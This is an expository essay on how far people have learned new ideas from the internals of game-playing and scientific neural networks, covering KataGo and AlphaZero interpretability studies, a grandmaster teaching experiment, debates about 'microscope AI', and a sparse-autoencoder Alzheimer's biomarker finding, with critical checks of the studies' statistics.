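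The Go study starts from the winner forecast of KataGo's network, without search. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, convert White's chance of winning, *p*, into an advantage score:

$$v=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The score is 0 when the game is even and 1 when White has a 73% chance of winning. The researchers wanted to divide this score among sets of stones rather than single stones, because two stones that do little on their own may capture a group together.

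To measure what a set of stones does jointly, they removed stones from the board and recorded how the forecast changed. Take an invented example with two stones, A and B. Suppose the score is 0 with neither stone on the board, 0.3 with only A, 0.2 with only B and 1.1 with both. Separately the stones account for 0.5, so the remaining 0.6 comes from the combination. For a set *S* of any size, the formula is

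$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

Here *v*(*T*) is the score when, of the stones under study, only those in *T* remain, and |*S*| is the number of stones in *S*. Zhou and colleagues call *I*(*S*) an interaction. They also allowed for "or" interactions, which take effect when any stone in the set is present. In a ladder, for example, either of two stones in the path might be enough to save the fleeing group.

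The number of boards to evaluate doubles with each additional stone studied, so the researchers used ten at a time, five of each colour, and left the rest of the position unchanged. That takes 1,024 boards per position. The positions came from games that KataGo played against itself.

The interactions always add up to the network's score. The same would be true of any function of the stones, even a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence that KataGo reasons in terms of these sets. It would be more informative if a few interactions were enough to approximate the score. Zhou and colleagues report that 80% to 85% of the interactions had negligible effects, and that more than 90% had small effects after they refined the method.

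However, some of this simplicity comes from the fitting method. For each of the 1,024 boards, the method divides the score between "and" and "or" interactions in the way that makes their total size as small as possible. It can also shift each score by up to 0.38 to allow for noise, which is enough to turn an even position into a 59% chance for White.

At first, most of the strong interactions involved many stones, which suggests that they were specific to one board and wouldn't recur in other games. The researchers traced this to boards on which one side had far more stones than the other. Such boards are rare in KataGo's training, and its score levels off on them. To correct for this, their refinement subtracted the average score for each degree of imbalance.

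Even with the correction, many of the altered boards would never arise in a game. Removing one stone can kill a living group or leave a shape that no sequence of sensible moves would produce. KataGo's forecasts are wrong even for some legal positions that are rare in its training games, such as those with circular groups. An odd interaction may therefore come from bad forecasts on the altered boards. Errors also accumulate, because the interaction among all ten stones combines 1,024 separate forecasts.

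Zhou and colleagues made an unusually systematic study of KataGo's outputs. Their method gives KataGo a series of boards and records the win rate it forecasts for each, without reading any activations. The method would also work on a program whose network was completely hidden, as long as the program reported a win rate. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the interactions as knowledge encoded in the network.

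### Shapes that puzzled professionals

A single position produced about 100 to 250 notable interactions, which is too many to teach. The researchers looked for smaller sets of stones that occurred within many of them, which they call coalitions. They gave each coalition *T* a share of every interaction that contains it:

$$\varphi(T)=\sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{|T|}{|S|}\left[I_{\text{and}}(S)+I_{\text{or}}(S)\right]$$

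If a pair of stones has an interaction of 0.6 and also belongs to a trio with an interaction of 0.9, the pair's value is 0.6 + ⅔ × 0.9, or 1.2. Positive values favour White and negative ones Black. Professional Go players helped the researchers choose 50 coalitions of stones, and the researchers then calculated their values.

Some values made sense to the players. In one position, adding one white stone to a shape lowered the shape's value for White, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. In another, a white stone that protected four others had a higher value than one that the players agreed did little.

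Other values puzzled the professionals. One set of three stones had a value of 1.00 for White, while a set that shared two of those stones had a value of 1.15 for Black. In another game, exchanging one stone in a set of four changed the value from 1.34 for White to 1.71 for Black, and they couldn't explain the change. The method also rated a black stone as nearly worthless, though the players considered it valuable.

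Zhou and colleagues count the puzzling cases as new insights into Go. But they don't report playing out the positions to see whether KataGo was right, or checking whether the same shape had a similar value on other boards. Without these checks, a surprising value could equally be a discovery, a mistake by KataGo or a by-product of removing stones.

According to a footnote, the players were also authors of the paper, so their comments aren't an independent assessment. The study didn't test whether any player improved, although its full title includes the words "and Let People Learn". At most, it provides judgments about shapes in individual positions, and the judgments that might be new are the least certain.

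### How AlphaZero acquired human chess concepts

Work on chess went further, beginning with a study of concepts that people already had. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), co-written with former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, examined the version of AlphaZero that had taught itself chess. The researchers had many ready-made labels because programmers had written many human concepts into the evaluation rules of older chess programs. These concepts ranged from passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop, to mobility, which measures how freely the pieces can move.

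Researchers trained probes for each concept on every block of the network and on many versions saved during training. The probes showed which concepts the network encoded, when they appeared and at what depth. Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the raw board description, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant to them.

The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the output depended mainly on material (the number and strength of each side's pieces). King safety and mobility became important later. Many concepts became readable at about the same early stage, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing fast. Concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run. But AlphaZero's openings didn't evolve in the same order as human openings.

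None of these concepts could be new to chess players, since players had supplied the labels. McGrath and colleagues treated the study as groundwork, because they thought further attempts to understand the network would probably fail if it contained nothing that people recognised. They acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation. The probes' predictions were also incomplete, so the network may hold knowledge that no human label covers. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, concludes that researchers should now expect to find human-understandable concepts, existing or new, in a wider range of systems.

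In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found evidence that Leela Chess Zero's network plans ahead even without search. In positions with one clearly best line, a probe could predict the network's own move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and changing activations on the squares of future moves disrupted its choice. These findings are about how the network chooses moves, and chess players learned no new plan from them.

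### Searching for concepts without labels

Several of McGrath's co-authors then looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked. They released a first account, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in October 2023. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) published the full study in PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone solve a task. They assume the network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, given by a list of weights **v**. The weighted sum **v** · **z** measures how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations **z**.

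To find such directions without labels, they used AlphaZero's search. For any position, the search finds a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it carries out some plan, the concept behind the plan should be more strongly present along that line. The researchers therefore looked for the solution to

$$\min_{\mathbf v}\lVert\mathbf v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf v\cdot\mathbf z_t^{+}\ \ge\ \mathbf v\cdot\mathbf z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every move } t$$

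**z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising the sum of the sizes of the weights tends to produce directions that use few activations. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers added further conditions from rejected lines that branch off a few moves later, to make a meaningless solution less likely.

This produces a great many directions. Most represent familiar ideas or work in only one position, so the researchers filtered them:

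1. Take two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, with the stronger one ahead by 75 Elo points, enough to score about 61% against the other. Keep positions in which their policies prefer different moves.
2. Search these positions and calculate directions in two of the network's later layers.
3. For each direction, find other positions where the same **v** satisfies the inequalities. These positions are the concept's prototypes.
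4. Choose as a "student" the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
5. Train the student to imitate the final network on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest. Compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Discard concepts that don't teach the student anything useful.
6. Try to rebuild **v** from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, then from the same number of patterns in human games. Keep the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns give the closer match for every number of patterns tried.

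The teaching stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty test in step 6 removed 27.1% of what remained. At these rates, about 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teaching stage, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

As a useful safeguard, the teaching stage tests the student on positions it hasn't seen. In the examples Schut and colleagues show, 50 rounds of training on a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on that concept than students trained on random positions.

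But they did better on random positions too, so some of the benefit must have been general, perhaps because the prototypes were more instructive than ordinary positions. The researchers had also picked a student that did badly on the prototypes, so it had plenty to learn from them.

The novelty test is weaker. It uses AlphaZero's own network to compare AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters, and it doesn't measure whether any player knows the idea. A familiar idea could pass the test if it came up in kinds of positions that people seldom reach.

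Schut and colleagues have some evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games don't. In one layer of its network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from human games. In the other layer they used, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw descriptions of the board showed no such difference, with 728 directions for AlphaZero and 730 for people, so the researchers concluded that the extra variety didn't come simply from more varied positions. But this check can miss unusual arrangements, because the same pieces can occupy the same squares equally often in two sets of games and still be combined differently.

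They admit that novelty is partly subjective and that their method doesn't produce written descriptions of concepts. Describing a new idea in ordinary words would also make it sound like the old ideas those words stand for.

### Four grandmasters before and after

Schut and colleagues tested whether four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles could learn the concepts. Each studied three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles that exemplified the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

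| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the first accounts for five of the eleven extra solutions. The other three went from solving 13 of 40 to 19 of 39. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

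Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error seems too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a total gain of eleven puzzles. Because each change is a whole number of puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain would still be hard to attribute to chance alone, but the result would be much less secure than with 0.12. Calculating the standard error this way also treats the concepts as independent, although each grandmaster contributed several.

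The lack of a control group is a bigger worry than chance. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with four puzzles per concept, one set could easily be harder than the other. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After a dozen puzzles in which the obvious move was wrong, a strong player might start looking for quiet or strange moves in every position.

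Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that a hint of this kind should affect grandmasters less than weaker players, because grandmasters already look for hidden ideas routinely. That is plausible, but the grandmasters solved only a quarter of the puzzles at first, so they could still have adjusted to the hint. The experiment with student networks included a comparison with random positions to account for general learning, but the one with grandmasters did not.

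The scoring adds another uncertainty, because a player could raise the score by learning which moves AlphaZero tends to choose, and a good move that AlphaZero ranked second counted as a failure. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one. A later forum post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, states flatly that grandmasters can improve their play by observing these positions, which is more than the evidence supports.

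### What the puzzles taught

In the best-explained puzzle, the grandmaster, playing White, wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop goes back to e3. It is again Black's move, and the only difference from the position the grandmaster wanted is that Black's pawn is now on h6.

That pawn weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White stands better after the sacrifice because the pawn is on h6, and would be lost otherwise.

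A player can learn a lot from this example, including a reason for the first move. But that reason comes from comparing two variations that differ by one pawn, not from the list of weights that led the researchers to the puzzle. Redecker worked out why KataGo's move gained points in problem 120 in much the same way.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against weaknesses to reach long-term or defensive goals, often by improving piece placement. That description would fit many good chess moves. They concede that it may not be immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common.

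To learn more about the concept, the researchers graphed its links to concepts that people had already labelled. It was connected to space, meaning the area a side controls, and to recapturing pieces. These links relate the concept to familiar ideas, but a player can't learn from them when to sacrifice a queen.

The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. The participants called some of AlphaZero's moves "something new" and "not natural", and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution. Schut and colleagues say the individual elements were known but the combination was surprising. This resembles the view among Go players that the programs mostly taught them how far to take ideas they already had.

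If the gains are real and specific to the concepts, these concepts count as principles, because people learned them from examples and applied them to new positions, though nobody has managed to put them into words. The study doesn't provide a theory, because a grandmaster can't use a concept's definition to find the right move without AlphaZero.

This is still the best evidence that people have learned something new with the help of a program's internals, but the internals had a limited role. Activations determined which positions belonged together, but the grandmasters saw only positions and lines of play, which are outputs. They might have learned as much from a collection of AlphaZero's most surprising moves, chosen without using activations. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody received such a collection.

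### Has anyone tried this in Go?

One search up to October 2026 found no attempt to repeat the grandmaster experiment in Go, though there may be one. The closest follow-up it found was by Press and Golubev, who cite Schut's study but don't use KataGo's activations or test whether Go players learn from their motifs.

Recent writing about learning from superhuman programs still takes its Go examples from the programs' outputs. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, a co-author of the original AlphaGo paper, says he was delighted that the programs' creative moves had improved human play and that he looks forward to AI teaching people more new things. *AI Finds A Way* also suggests that learning has become easier because models can now explain their reasoning in English, but its example is LoGos, whose training didn't reward true explanations.

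Go would be a good place to repeat the experiment because anyone can download KataGo's networks. Schut and colleagues can't share AlphaZero's code or games, which are proprietary. Researchers could compare KataGo networks from different stages of training, look for directions in their activations and teach the resulting positions to professionals. They could also use KataGo's score estimate to measure how many points each answer lost, so a player wouldn't fail for choosing an equally good move.

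A control group of professionals should study equally surprising KataGo moves that the researchers selected without using activations. If the group that studied the concepts then did better on the same test, the internals would have added something that the moves alone did not.

Such a study would have to be much larger than the one in chess. Suppose the concept group solved 47% of the final puzzles, as the grandmasters did, and the control group improved half as much, to 36%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 300 answers from each group, even if every answer were independent. At 12 puzzles per player, they would need about 25 professionals in each group.

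## What explains the gap between learning from moves and learning from internals?

Go professionals have rebuilt their openings from the moves that programs play. Nothing comparable has come from studying the networks' internals. The best evidence that people can learn from internals is still a study of four chess grandmasters. Some AI researchers had hoped for much more, and their explanations for the shortfall suggest different expectations for other fields.

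### Microscope AI

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) calls the hope "microscope AI". Olah, who then led the OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks, proposes training a model to predict a body of data, inspecting it to find out what it has learned, and using those findings to decide what to do. Developers usually train a model to use its answers or to let it act. His example is Google Translate. People normally use its translations, but with microscope AI they would study what the system has learned about languages in order to translate.

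By this definition, Go players have never used a microscope, because the moves and win rates they study are outputs, like translations. A Go network also learns by playing rather than by predicting a fixed body of data, but a researcher can still inspect it after training without letting it play.

Olah liked the idea because a model that people only inspect seems safer than one that acts. But he ranked it last among four uses for interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, behind checking models for faults, designing them deliberately, and giving them feedback on how they reach their answers. He agreed that such models probably couldn't compete with systems that act. Still, he thought that with enough work, researchers could turn a network into readable code, even if it were as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system.

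Olah also expected the difficulty to depend on how capable the network is. Weak networks have muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones, and stronger networks have clearer ones. He guessed that beyond human level, the concepts stay clear but become alien to people. When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on this scale, he said he could only speculate, but he thought it must have abstractions that players lack and hoped people could understand them with effort.

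### Filan's challenge

In 2021 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, challenged people to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. The program had to be the strongest available or practically as strong. For most people, the strongest available was KataGo. Anyone who found it too hard to understand could build a more readable program, as long as it played as well. Understanding a program that had since been surpassed would earn a "silver medal".

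A successful challenger should be able to predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who copies its moves. They should also be able to write a new program that plays just like the old one without copying all its numbers.

Filan chose Go partly because Go programs have to plan, while most interpretability research dealt with perception. Mathematicians had also worked out some of the answers for late endgames. In the discussion that followed, he said he would be surprised if the task took fewer than ten person-years, and that he wasn't sure it was realistic.

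KataGo's trouble with circular groups shows how demanding his standard was. Someone who had met it would have known about the weakness before any attacker exploited it.

### Knowledge that has no short statement

One participant in the discussion, interstice, suspected that much of a program's knowledge might amount to a very long sum:

$$\text{evaluation}=w_1f_1+w_2f_2+\dots+w_{20000}f_{20000}$$

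Each *f* measures some feature of the board, and each *w* sets how much that feature counts. The weights may simply be the numbers that best predict the winner, with no pattern that would let anyone state them briefly.

How much a player could learn from such a sum depends on how evenly the features contribute. Suppose the 20,000 features vary independently. If they all contribute equally, any ten explain only 0.05% of the variation in the evaluation, and learning them is almost useless. If contributions fall off steeply, so that feature number *i* explains 1/*i*² as much variation as the first, the top ten explain about 94%, and a teacher could do a lot with them.

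The studies of Go networks don't establish which case is more typical. Leela Zero's response to ladder breakers depends largely on one channel, which resembles the steep case, but Du picked ladders because they are unusually simple.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen ask how far anyone can compress the knowledge needed for perfect play. They imagine a program called OmegaGo, which looks up the best move in a table of every legal position. With about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions at 592 bits each, the table would take up more than 10¹⁷³ bits. A Leela Zero network takes up about 90 megabytes, or less than 10⁹ bits.

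A very short program could also play perfectly by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could finish the search. A player therefore needs a description that is both short enough to learn and quick enough to use during a game.

In their view, skill at Go consists of many "mini skills" that are hard to put into words. The record since 2016 fits this view, because most of the general principles players have drawn from the programs have run into counterexamples.

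The endgame is a good reason to think the opening may have a short theory that nobody has found yet. A few rules give the exact values of many endgame positions with corridors and half-captured stones, even though these positions look like a mass of special cases. Before mathematicians found those rules, a player could reasonably have concluded that no short theory existed.

### What "know" means

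Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that Filan's challenge stretched the word "know" so far that it was no longer well defined, and asked him to restate the goal without it. In some senses of the word, Ngo said, the goal would be unmanageable, like turning an athlete's instincts into a list of statements. He granted that a trained network knows a lot about Go, but compared this to what a dog knows about running.

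Filan replied that the list should cover the athlete's instincts, but that its statements could take the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y". He saw finding a better definition as part of the challenge. Ngo thought this sounded like a return to the hand-written rules of early AI, an approach that had already failed in Go.

One way to avoid the word is to test whether a person can predict the program's moves. But another participant pointed out that anyone who could always predict them would play at least as well as the program. Filan said he would also accept an inexact description of how the program responds to different strategies, if it captured the relevant details.

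Ngo's objection applies to the Hex program, whose network encoded which points were irrelevant even though the program played on them. Whether it "knew" they were irrelevant depends on how "know" is defined, so further measurements can't settle the question. But that ambiguity doesn't explain why players have learned so little from the internals, since professionals took up the early 3-3 invasion without first deciding what it meant for AlphaGo to know that the move was good.

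*AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a 2017 blog post from the university research project REINS, instead describes human knowledge of Go as largely explicit and AlphaGo's as entirely implicit, so that people can extract AlphaGo's knowledge only by playing against it.

That was a fair description of a program whose network nobody outside DeepMind could inspect. Since then, Du has predicted Leela Zero's odd passing habit by studying its network. Human knowledge is also less explicit than the post suggests. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that players often explain a move by saying it felt right.

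### Answers on request

A participant called Nisan supported the challenge as long as nobody had to hold all the knowledge at once. Nisan imagined a system that could correctly explain any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested two similar goals. One was a system that can tell people anything the model has learned. The other was an object, which might be enormous, that people could read one piece at a time, much like Olah's very long code.

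On this view, the gap exists partly because people have been looking for a lesson that one person can hold in mind. Programmers understand Linux well enough to repair it, though nobody expects any one of them to remember all of it.

Christiano considered chess endgame tables an easy case. For every position with only a few pieces, these tables list the result, such as a win for White, but not the reasons for it. KataGo likewise gives Go players as many evaluations as they like without the reasons behind them, and the explanations that language models write for Go moves may be false.

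Researchers would therefore need a way to check an answering system's explanations. For example, if the explanation is that a move works because of one stone, a researcher could remove that stone and see whether the network still rates the move highly. Players would also have to know what to ask. Before AlphaGo, hardly anyone would have asked about a shortened 3-3 invasion in the opening.

A player can't consult such a system during a tournament game either. Nisan also suggested compressing the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professionals, which again would work only if the knowledge can be compressed.

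### Strength that comes from search

AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without search, which suggests that much of what players admire in a program may not be in its network. Search also produces refutations that people can follow, because each is a sequence of moves that anyone can play out on a board. Search could explain both why players learn from outputs and why researchers find so little in the weights.

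The explanation is weaker for more recent programs. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen write that a modern network's policy is already superhuman before any search, but elsewhere in the same article they say that networks reach that level when combined with search. If the first statement is right, the weights do contain judgement that no human has.

Another participant in Filan's discussion, gjm, thought that the advantage of chess programs comes more from tactics, and that of Go programs more from judging positions. That would make Go networks the better place to look for lessons, though gjm wasn't very confident of this.

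### Looking only for concepts with names

Probes miss any idea that nobody has labelled, a limit that sparse autoencoders don't have. According to *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, sparse autoencoders tend to do worse than probes but offer a way to find new concepts. A language model can suggest names for the features that an autoencoder finds, but rigorously checking the names of many features costs more than some research groups can afford.

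Researchers may also not be looking for new concepts. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) observes that people test most scientific models on how well they predict and don't treat them as sources of new ideas. Programmers likewise judged Go networks by the games they won.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who coined the term "microscope AI" and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that networks are easier to interpret than most researchers believe. He reconsidered a famous neuron (a single unit) in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes, because it also responds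 to cats' faces and pool tables.

In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. His preliminary figure for a more recent model is around 90%, according to the blogger thezvi, who warns in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable. The sampling error on the 70% is only about four points either way. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning, since a vague enough description can cover almost anything.

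Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told Hindustan Times that explaining single neurons doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron may do something quite different in combination with others. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* says interpretability is still very far from its goal and quotes Olah's remark that much of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

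If Cammarata is right, some of the channels in Go networks that nobody could interpret may have simple meanings that people overlooked. But people could recognise the neuron's role as soon as someone asked what foxes and cars have in common, because everyone already knows what a pointed shape is. With a Go concept that players don't have, the right question might not be enough, and they might have to learn to sort positions by the concept before they could name it.

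### Unequal effort

A simpler explanation is that far more people have studied the programs' outputs than their internals. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe how quickly computer analysis became available to students in a university course on Go. In early 2019 the instructor could show students one analysis, prepared on a dedicated computer. A year later, a program analysed most of the students' games, and by the second half of 2020 the Go server they used gave them an analysis immediately. Professionals train with the programs because their income depends on winning.

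Few people have studied the internals of a Go network, and many of those who have were using Go to test a method. Du had a few months as an intern. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly complains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability in AI as a whole gets less attention than the constant release of new models, though it is arguably more important. Anthropic has a stake in this because it hopes to profit from interpretability.

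However, people also put effort where they expect results. Players took up analysis software because it showed them their mistakes from the start. If pictures of activations had helped anyone win games, professionals would probably have started studying them too. So the gap may be part of the reason there is so little research.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different results. Researchers could test most of these predictions with existing Go programs.

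| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge has no short statement | Any rules short enough to learn play far worse than the network they came from | A short set of rules that keeps most of the network's strength |
| "Know" is undefined | Researchers agree on the measurements but not on what the network knows | Different definitions give much the same list of knowledge |
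| Nobody can hold it all | Players improve while they can consult an answering system, then lose most of the gain | Players keep the gain without the system |
| The strength lies in search | Internals explain the moves a network prefers by itself, but not those that search overturns | Internals explain both kinds equally well |
| Methods find only named concepts | Methods without labels find unfamiliar features that players can learn to use | Such methods find only familiar features, even after much work |
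| Effort is unequal | Discoveries increase with the hours spent on internals | With equal hours, studying moves still teaches far more |

The endgame allows an especially informative test because a short theory of it exists. Researchers who don't know combinatorial game theory could study a network's activations on boards full of corridors, with the search switched off. If they arrived at something like temperature on their own, their methods would be good enough to discover a new idea. If the same methods then failed in the opening, that would suggest that the knowledge there can't be stated briefly, or at least that the network doesn't use a short statement of it.

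If they failed but a probe trained on calculated temperatures succeeded, the main obstacle would be naming the concept. If the probe failed as well, the network probably wouldn't contain temperature in any simple form. A further explanation for the gap could then be that the subject has a short theory the network never learned, because rules of thumb were good enough to win its training games. In that case, reading the network perfectly would reveal the rules of thumb but not the theory.

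To test how much of the gap comes from unequal effort, researchers could train a program on a new board game. One team would study the program's moves and another its internals, for the same number of hours. Each team would then teach a group of beginners, and researchers would compare the beginners' results to see which kind of study had taught more. Go no longer allows a fair comparison because players have already spent ten years studying the programs' moves.

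### Is Go a fair test?

Go makes it unusually easy to learn from a program's outputs. A player can check any position with KataGo within seconds, as often as they like. A bad recommendation usually fails when a strong opponent attacks it, and the rules make clear who won.

Many sciences have none of these advantages. In describing its work with the Mayo Clinic, Goodfire points out that DNA models work with sequences that people can't read the way they read text. Amodei writes that models have become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that people often find the predicted patterns hard to understand and gain no biological insight from them. Researchers can query such a model easily, but they may need a laboratory experiment or a clinical study to check its predictions.

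Internals might therefore be more useful in biology than in Go, because people can learn less from a biology model's outputs. But they are also harder to trust in biology, because a medical model may learn about the equipment that processed the blood samples, while a Go network learns from the exact rules of the game.

Some work so far has only recovered what biologists already knew. IBM's *AI starts to explain itself in drug discovery labs* reports on an MIT study that applied a sparse autoencoder to a model of protein sequences and found that some features matched known protein families and functions. Like the Go probes that detect familiar terms, these matches are a useful check on the method but not a discovery. *Genome-Factory* (2025) describes a similar tool for DNA models as an initial step, not a fully validated tool for biological discovery.

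### An Alzheimer's marker from a model's internals

Goodfire makes a bolder claim about a project with Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to brain diseases. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large general-purpose model).

Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including fragments that circulate in blood, and on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that affects which genes are active. A classifier that used Pleiades' activations could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, but its accuracy didn't show which signals mattered. According to a Goodfire customer story, Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could test specific ones in the laboratory.

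Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in early 2026, describes the search. Probes showed that the last layer of Pleiades encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and traced which features the classifier relied on. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

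They tested the idea without using Pleiades' predictions. They calculated seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the average, for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in data from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. They built a small statistical formula from these 11 and tested it on 25 people from a separate group. They also built formulas from the older kinds of evidence. The table gives the chance that each formula ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing scores 0.5.

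| Evidence used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

This is a better check than those in the Go and chess studies. The formula is simple enough to read, and it was tested on new people against doctors' diagnoses, whereas the other studies relied on another program's evaluations.

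But 25 people is a very small sample. The interval for fragment length starts barely above guessing and overlaps so much with the interval for methylation that the ranking could change in a larger sample. The formula also scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients and healthy people. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the formula may be specific to Alzheimer's, but it could also mean that the formula doesn't carry over well to new data.

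Goodfire is open about most of this. In its post, it describes the work as an early proof of concept and warns that fragment length may reflect how the laboratories collected the samples, not the disease. Larger tests are under way. Others have described the work less carefully. For example, the trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades "demonstrated" that fragment patterns can serve as a new class of biomarkers.

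The concept wasn't new either, since cancer researchers already used fragment lengths to look for tumours. If the result holds up, it will show that a known measurement is informative about another disease. That is close to what Go players say they learned from the programs about familiar shapes.

The team might have reached the same conclusion from outputs alone, by shortening the input fragments and recording how the prediction changed. But they would first have had to suspect that length mattered, and they were expecting something else when the sparse autoencoder pointed to it.
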